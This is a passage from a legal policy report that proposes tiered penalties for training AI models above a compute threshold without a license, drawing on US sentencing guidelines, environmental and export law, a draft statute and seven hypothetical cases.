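The table uses the offense levels in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) and the ranges for a person with little or no criminal record. It leaves out adjustments such as those for a guilty plea or a leading role in the crime.

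| Offense | Longest prison term | Offense level | Guideline range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent, continuing discharge of a toxic substance without a permit | 1 year | 18 | 27–33 months, reduced to the 12-month maximum |
| Knowing discharge of the same kind | 3 years | 18 | 27–33 months |
| Knowing endangerment | 15 years | 24 | 51–63 months |
| Willful export violation, national security controls | 20 years | 26 | 63–78 months |
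| Willful export violation, most other controls | 20 years | 14 | 15–21 months |
| Building a reactor without a license | 10 years | 28 | 78–97 months |
| The same, with intent to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation | Life | 42 | 30 years to life |

For the two discharges, the pollution guideline starts at level 8 whether the polluter was careless or acted knowingly. It then adds six levels for a continuing discharge and four for the missing permit. The statutory maximum keeps the careless polluter's sentence lower.

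A note in the Commission's *2011 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* told judges that the pollution guideline "assumes knowing conduct" and that negligence might justify a lower sentence. The note is missing from the 2025 manual. The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) explains that the previous year's revision eliminated "departures", the procedure the note referred to. Judges can still use their general sentencing powers to give a careless defendant a shorter sentence.

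The U.S. Sentencing Commission sometimes grades penalties by mental state. Its guideline for involuntary manslaughter sets offense level 12 for criminal negligence, or 10 to 16 months in prison, and level 18 for recklessness, or 27 to 33 months.

The levels for danger are less consistent. The guideline adds nine levels if an ordinary pollution crime creates a substantial likelihood of death or serious injury, even if the defendant did not know of the danger. That would bring the knowing discharge in the table to level 27, above the level for knowing endangerment, although the three-year maximum for each count would still limit the sentence.

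Actual sentences in the pollution cases also vary widely. Hanousek received six months for negligence, while Allen Elias, the fertilizer company owner, received 17 years after a jury convicted him on several counts. These cases are prominent, so they don't show what a typical polluter receives.

An AI law needs a maximum sentence well above the expected one, but not many times higher. If the maximum is too close to the usual sentence, the judge has little room to punish a worse offender more severely. Section 309 has this weakness because the range for a continuing toxic discharge already approaches the three-year limit. By contrast, the 20-year maximum for export violations is about three times the top of the range for evading national security controls, so a prosecutor can threaten a sentence that a judge would be unlikely to impose.

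A new AI crime would have no sentencing guideline, so judges would look for the closest existing one. A judge who compared unlicensed training to storing hazardous waste without a permit would start at offense level 12, or 10 to 16 months in prison, while one who compared it to building a reactor without a license would start at level 28, or 78 to 97 months. Congress should tell the Sentencing Commission to write a guideline with separate levels for gross negligence, recklessness, knowledge and willfulness. Otherwise, the tiers in the statute may have little effect on sentences.

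### Different scales for companies and people

Section 309 applies the same daily fines to a company and to its employees. An engineer convicted of knowingly working on the example run could in theory owe $4.5 million, which would ruin most people. For the company, the same fine would be less than 1% of the run's cost. A judge would probably impose far less on the engineer, because vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 3572* (2020) lists income, earning capacity and the burden on dependents among the factors a judge must consider. But an AI law should cap fines for individuals in dollars and base fines for companies on the cost of the run, rather than leave the whole difference to the judge.

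A rich employer can also pay its managers' fines for them. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which punishes bribery of foreign officials, forbids this, and a licensing law should too.

The Commission's fine tables would do little to fill the gap for companies. *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) raises the amounts for individuals and organizations, using a method the Commission last applied in 2015. But the organizational table does not apply to pollution or export offenses, and it probably would not apply to an AI offense either unless the Commission added that offense.

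Probation may do more than a fine to change how a company behaves. A judge could require the company to report its daily operations, pay for an outside monitor and give the monitor access to its job logs. Five years of probation would cover several generations of models. Probation can also replace a short prison term for an individual who poses no continuing danger, especially when the offense was gross negligence.

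An industry ban keeps a reckless manager away from future training runs, which a fine cannot do. Judges can already bar a convicted person from a related occupation, but only as a condition of probation or of supervision after prison, so a longer ban would need its own provision. The ten-year ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could end a manager's career because the field changes so quickly. A licensing law could instead ban managers from directing or authorizing runs above the threshold, while letting them do other AI work. The ban should apply only to managers who were at least reckless, since a careless manager can be retrained.

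### Repeat offenders

The higher maximums in section 309 apply only after an earlier conviction, which would often come too late for AI training. A frontier run can take 90 days, while Cadence agreed to plead guilty ten years after the government listed its customer. A developer could complete many unlicensed runs before its first conviction and face only first-offense penalties for all of them.

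For civil penalties, Congress could apply the higher maximum to any run that continues or begins after the agency sends the developer a written notice of violation. The developer should be able to challenge the first notice before it pays the higher amount. For prison terms, an earlier conviction is a better basis for the higher maximum. Under *Apprendi*, a judge can rely on an earlier conviction without a jury finding, but a jury would have to find that the defendant had received a notice.

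The increase for repeat offenses should apply to any company that takes over the business, as well as to the company that was convicted. Otherwise, a company could move its chips and staff to a new subsidiary and be treated as a first offender. A manager's record should count separately, so that a manager already convicted of unlicensed training cannot avoid the longer prison term by changing employers. Doubling the penalty helps only if the original penalty is large enough. Twice the Clean Water Act's top fine for a knowing violation would still be less than 2% of the cost of the example training run.

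## A draft penalty section applied to seven cases

A one-page penalty section can cover civil liability without fault, a misdemeanor for gross negligence and a series of increasingly serious felonies. The text below is an illustration written for this report and is not taken from any law or bill. Italics mark choices a reasonable drafter could make differently.

> **Penalties for unlicensed training**
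>
> (a) One run. All operations used to train one model count as one run, whoever performs them. Companies that act together or share an owner count as one developer.
>
> (b) Civil penalty. A developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model without a license owes a civil penalty of up to *10% of the standard cost of the operations above 10^26*, whatever its mental state.
>
> (c) Gross negligence. A person who directs or authorizes such a run is guilty of a misdemeanor, with up to one year in prison, if he or she *was grossly negligent* in failing to arrange a reviewed forecast, a daily total and a named employee with authority to stop the run, or in failing to act on a clear warning that the run would pass 10^26 operations.
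>
> (d) Recklessness. *A person who directs or authorizes such a run is guilty of a felony, with up to two years in prison, if he or she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk that it will pass 10^26 operations without a license.*
>
> (e) Knowledge. A person who directs or authorizes such a run is guilty of a felony, with up to five years in prison, if he or she knows that it has used, or is practically certain to use, more than 10^26 operations and that the developer has no license for it. *Not knowing that the law required a license is no defense*, unless the person described the run truthfully to the agency and followed its written answer.
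>
> (f) Willfulness. The maximum under (e) is *eight years* if the person also knew that the run was unlawful without a license.
>
> (g) Danger and hostile intent. The maximum under (e) is ten years if the person knew that the agency had refused a license for substantially the same run on safety grounds, or had found the run dangerous. It is *20 years* if the person's purpose was to kill or seriously injure people, or to give a foreign government a military or intelligence advantage over the United States.
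>
> (h) Fines. A company is responsible for the mental state of *anyone working on the run*. Its maximum is 25% of the run's standard cost for gross negligence, 50% for recklessness, 100% for knowledge, 200% for willfulness and 300% under (g). The government may seek this amount as a civil penalty or a criminal fine but may not collect it twice. An individual's fine may not exceed $100,000 for the misdemeanor or $250,000 for a felony, and the employer may not pay it.

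The standard cost is the number of operations multiplied by a price the agency publishes. A full bill would also need separate provisions on attempts, false records and the agency's power to stop a run or seal a model.

### Where a drafter could choose otherwise

Recklessness is the most debatable tier. A drafter who dislikes felonies for people who hoped to stay within the law could delete paragraph (d), but should then widen (c) to cover known risks. Otherwise, the executive who approved a run after her engineers put the chance of passing the threshold at one in five might have committed no crime if she had a reviewed forecast, a daily total and someone able to stop the run. She would have taken every step listed in (c), and a one-in-five chance is hardly a clear warning.

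Congress could also use ordinary negligence in (c), at the risk of punishing small slips. The 10% rate in (b) is partly a guess. It should be high enough to make companies check their meters and low enough to be fair to those that did. Congress could waive the penalty in (b) for a developer that reports its own mistake before the agency finds it.

The line on ignorance of the law determines whether an honest misreading can be a felony. A drafter who thinks an honest misreading shouldn't be a felony could delete (e) and make (f) the basic felony, as in export control. One who wants simpler trials could keep (e), delete (f) and let the judge consider knowledge of the law at sentencing. The 20-year maximum for hostile intent is lower than the life sentence the U.S. Code allows in atomic energy law, on the assumption that prosecutors could add charges such as espionage or murder in the worst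 cases.

If the mental state of anyone working on the run counts, a company can't escape a higher penalty because its executives didn't read their email. Counting only the people in charge would be fairer to a company whose junior staff hid something from it.

### Seven versions of the example run

Unless the description says otherwise, each version involves 3 × 10^26 operations, 90 days and a standard cost of $500 million.

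| Version | Tier | Longest prison term | Most the company could owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful forecast proves wrong | Civil penalty | None | About $2.1 million |
| Nobody meters the run | Gross negligence | One year | $125 million |
| A manager overrides a warning | Recklessness | Two years | $500 million |
| The developer misreads the law | Knowledge | Five years | $500 million |
| Shell companies split the run | Willfulness | Eight years | $1 billion |
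| The developer trains after a denial | Danger | Ten years | $1.5 billion |
| The developer trains for a hostile state | Hostile intent | 20 years | $1.5 billion |

**A careful forecast proves wrong.** The company with the hidden meter fault planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations but reached 1.125 × 10^26. The corrected count is the decisive evidence. The company's care is no defense to liability, but it is a good reason to set the penalty far below the maximum of 10% of the $20.8 million that the excess operations cost.

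**Nobody meters the run.** The head of training extends a 24-day run to 90 days without asking for the total compute. The evidence against him is mostly that investigators find no reviewed forecast, no daily count and nobody assigned to check. His messages approving each extension show that he had several chances to ask. He will probably say he assumed somebody else was counting. That would be a fair answer if the company had given someone the job, but it hadn't. To charge him with knowledge, prosecutors would need something like a note showing he had worked out the total himself.

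**A manager overrides a warning.** On day 20 an engineer writes that the run will probably pass the threshold. The manager knows there is no license, replies that the team can't stop, and never checks the count again. His reply is the decisive evidence because it shows he read and understood the warning. He might argue that the engineer had raised false alarms before, but that would help him only if he had some reason to think this was another one.

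The run passes 10^26 operations on day 30, and from then on the daily totals show an actual violation rather than a risk of one. If prosecutors can prove that the manager opened even one total after that day and let the run continue, his crime becomes a knowing felony. The same is true if he believed the run was very likely over the threshold and told the engineer to stop sending totals so that he could avoid confirming it. Even if prosecutors can prove neither, the company's maximum penalty rises to $500 million, because the engineer saw the totals and her knowledge counts as the company's. If the law counted only the knowledge of the people in charge, the company would owe at most $250 million.

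**The developer misreads the law.** The managers know the size of the run and know they have no license, but they believe they don't need one because the model is only for internal use. The daily totals and their own emails prove the basic felony. Their belief is a defense to willfulness, and a lawyer's memo from before the run would support that defense. They would have a complete defense if they had asked the agency and been wrongly told that they didn't need a license.

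They would be innocent of the felony if they had instead thought that a license for an earlier run also covered this one, because they would not have known that the developer had "no license for it". The two mistakes seem about equally blameworthy. A drafter could treat them alike by stating that a mistake about what an existing license covers is no defense either, but this would convict more people who meant to comply.

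**Shell companies split the run.** Four companies each perform 7.5 × 10^25 operations, passing the partly trained model from one to the next. No company passes the threshold alone, but paragraph (a) adds their work together. Investigators would look for bank records that show a common owner and for files showing that each company started from the previous one's model. Cloud providers' logs would be especially useful, because the developer can't delete them.

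The owner will probably say that the companies existed for tax or financing reasons. Prosecutors should take this defense seriously because under *Ratzlaf*, the case about a gambler who split his bank transactions, dividing something into smaller amounts doesn't prove that a person knew doing so was illegal. To prove that knowledge, they would want evidence such as a message about staying under the limit or false statements to a cloud provider. Without it, the owner could still be guilty of the knowing felony, because he knew the combined total and knew that nobody had a license. Paragraph (a) also lets the government collect from the owner's main business when the shell companies have no money.

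**The developer trains after a denial.** The chief executive reads a letter refusing a license because the company's security is too weak, and she orders the run anyway. Prosecutors need to prove that she read the letter and to compare the run with the one described in the application. Her best defense is that she changed the design so much that the denial no longer applied. If the jury agrees, or if a court finds that the agency had no reasonable basis for its safety finding, she would probably still face eight years, because she knew from the letter that she needed a license.

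**The developer trains for a hostile state.** A foreign intelligence service pays the company, through a middleman, to train a model that can attack American power stations. The payments and the service's instructions are the decisive evidence. The company's executive will probably say he thought the middleman was an ordinary customer. If jurors have a reasonable doubt about his purpose, they can still convict him of the lesser willful or knowing felony.

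This version also reveals a gap in the draft. If the executive had obtained a license by describing the model as a translation tool, the run would not be unlicensed and none of these penalties would apply. The draft should say that a license obtained by fraud counts as no license. Export law would not reliably close the gap. S. 321, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress (2025), would forbid sending AI technology to China and apply the criminal penalties from export control, but it targets the transfer rather than the training. Prosecutors who acted before the model left the country would have to prove an attempt or a conspiracy.

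### The same cases under two simpler models

The first alternative follows export control law, where the U.S. Code punishes only willful violations, with up to 20 years in prison. The second, based on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is a single felony for recklessness with the same maximum. The actual bill may be narrower, because *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* in The Standard says the bill's prison term applies to reckless breaches of "certain provisions". The comparison uses the draft's threshold throughout so that only the mental state changes.

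| Version | Draft section | Willful crime only | Single reckless felony |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager overrides a warning | Two years | No crime | 20 years |
| The developer misreads the law | Five years | No crime | 20 years |
| Shell companies split the run | Eight years | 20 years | 20 years |

Under the willful model, the manager who overrode the warning avoids prison because he never knew that the run was over the threshold, and the managers who misread the law avoid it because they thought they were acting legally. The penalty for the owner of the shell companies rises from eight years to 20 if prosecutors can prove that he knew he was breaking the law, which is the hardest fact to prove. If they can't, he faces no criminal penalty.

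The careful developer's maximum civil penalty also rises, from $2.1 million to about $375 million, if "the value of the transaction" means the cost of the run. Commerce's settlement guidelines would normally lead to a much smaller penalty, but the company would be relying on the agency's restraint.

Under the single reckless felony, all three face 20 years. The managers who misread the law could argue that they had to be aware of a risk that the run was illegal, because Tom's Guide describes the offense as recklessly violating "the law". A court that followed *International Minerals*, the case about the unlabeled acid, would probably reject that argument and consider only what they knew about the run. Prosecutors would have a simple case to prove, but the statute would give judges no guidance on how to distinguish a manager who took a chance from an owner who built a scheme to deceive the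 agency.

Under this model, the careful developer's staff would not face prison, because they disregarded no known risk. But on a literal reading of the summary by Sanders and Casar, the company could still be dissolved over a hidden meter fault.

### A checklist for faults

Anyone can test a penalty section by applying it to the seven cases in order and recording the tier, the prison term and the most the company could owe in each. This will reveal most drafting faults.

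| Fault | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A gap between tiers | A clearly worse case gets the same charge as a milder one, or no charge | Under the Clean Water Act, a reckless polluter faces the same charge as a careless one |
| A heavier penalty for a lower mental state | A maximum falls as the cases get worse | The Clean Water Act's civil maximum is now higher than its fine for a knowing violation |
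| Two tiers proved by the same facts | Nobody can name a fact that the higher tier requires and the lower one doesn't | A bill has separate "knowing" and "willful" felonies but doesn't define "willful" |
| A missing mental state | The text doesn't say what the defendant must know about the training, the number of operations or the missing license | The 1968 ban on dealing in guns without a license |
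| A penalty too small to matter | The maximum pays for only a few hours or days of computing | The Atomic Energy Act's $10,000 fine, which pays for less than three minutes of the example run |

The drafter should check prison terms and monetary penalties separately, as section 309 of the Clean Water Act shows. A civil tier can omit a mental state requirement if the text says so expressly, but for a crime the drafter should check whether each element has one. The test for the size of a penalty should use what the company stands to gain as well as what it spent.

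The draft section has trouble with the second item. Its prison terms rise in order, yet the managers who honestly misread the law face up to five years, while the manager who knew he might be breaking it faces up to two. That order is right if penalties should follow what the managers knew about the run, but backwards if they should follow willingness to break the law. Congress could set both maximums at three years, or give a defense to people who described the run truthfully to a lawyer and relied on the written advice they received. The defense would be fairer to the managers but would also encourage companies to look for the most obliging lawyer.
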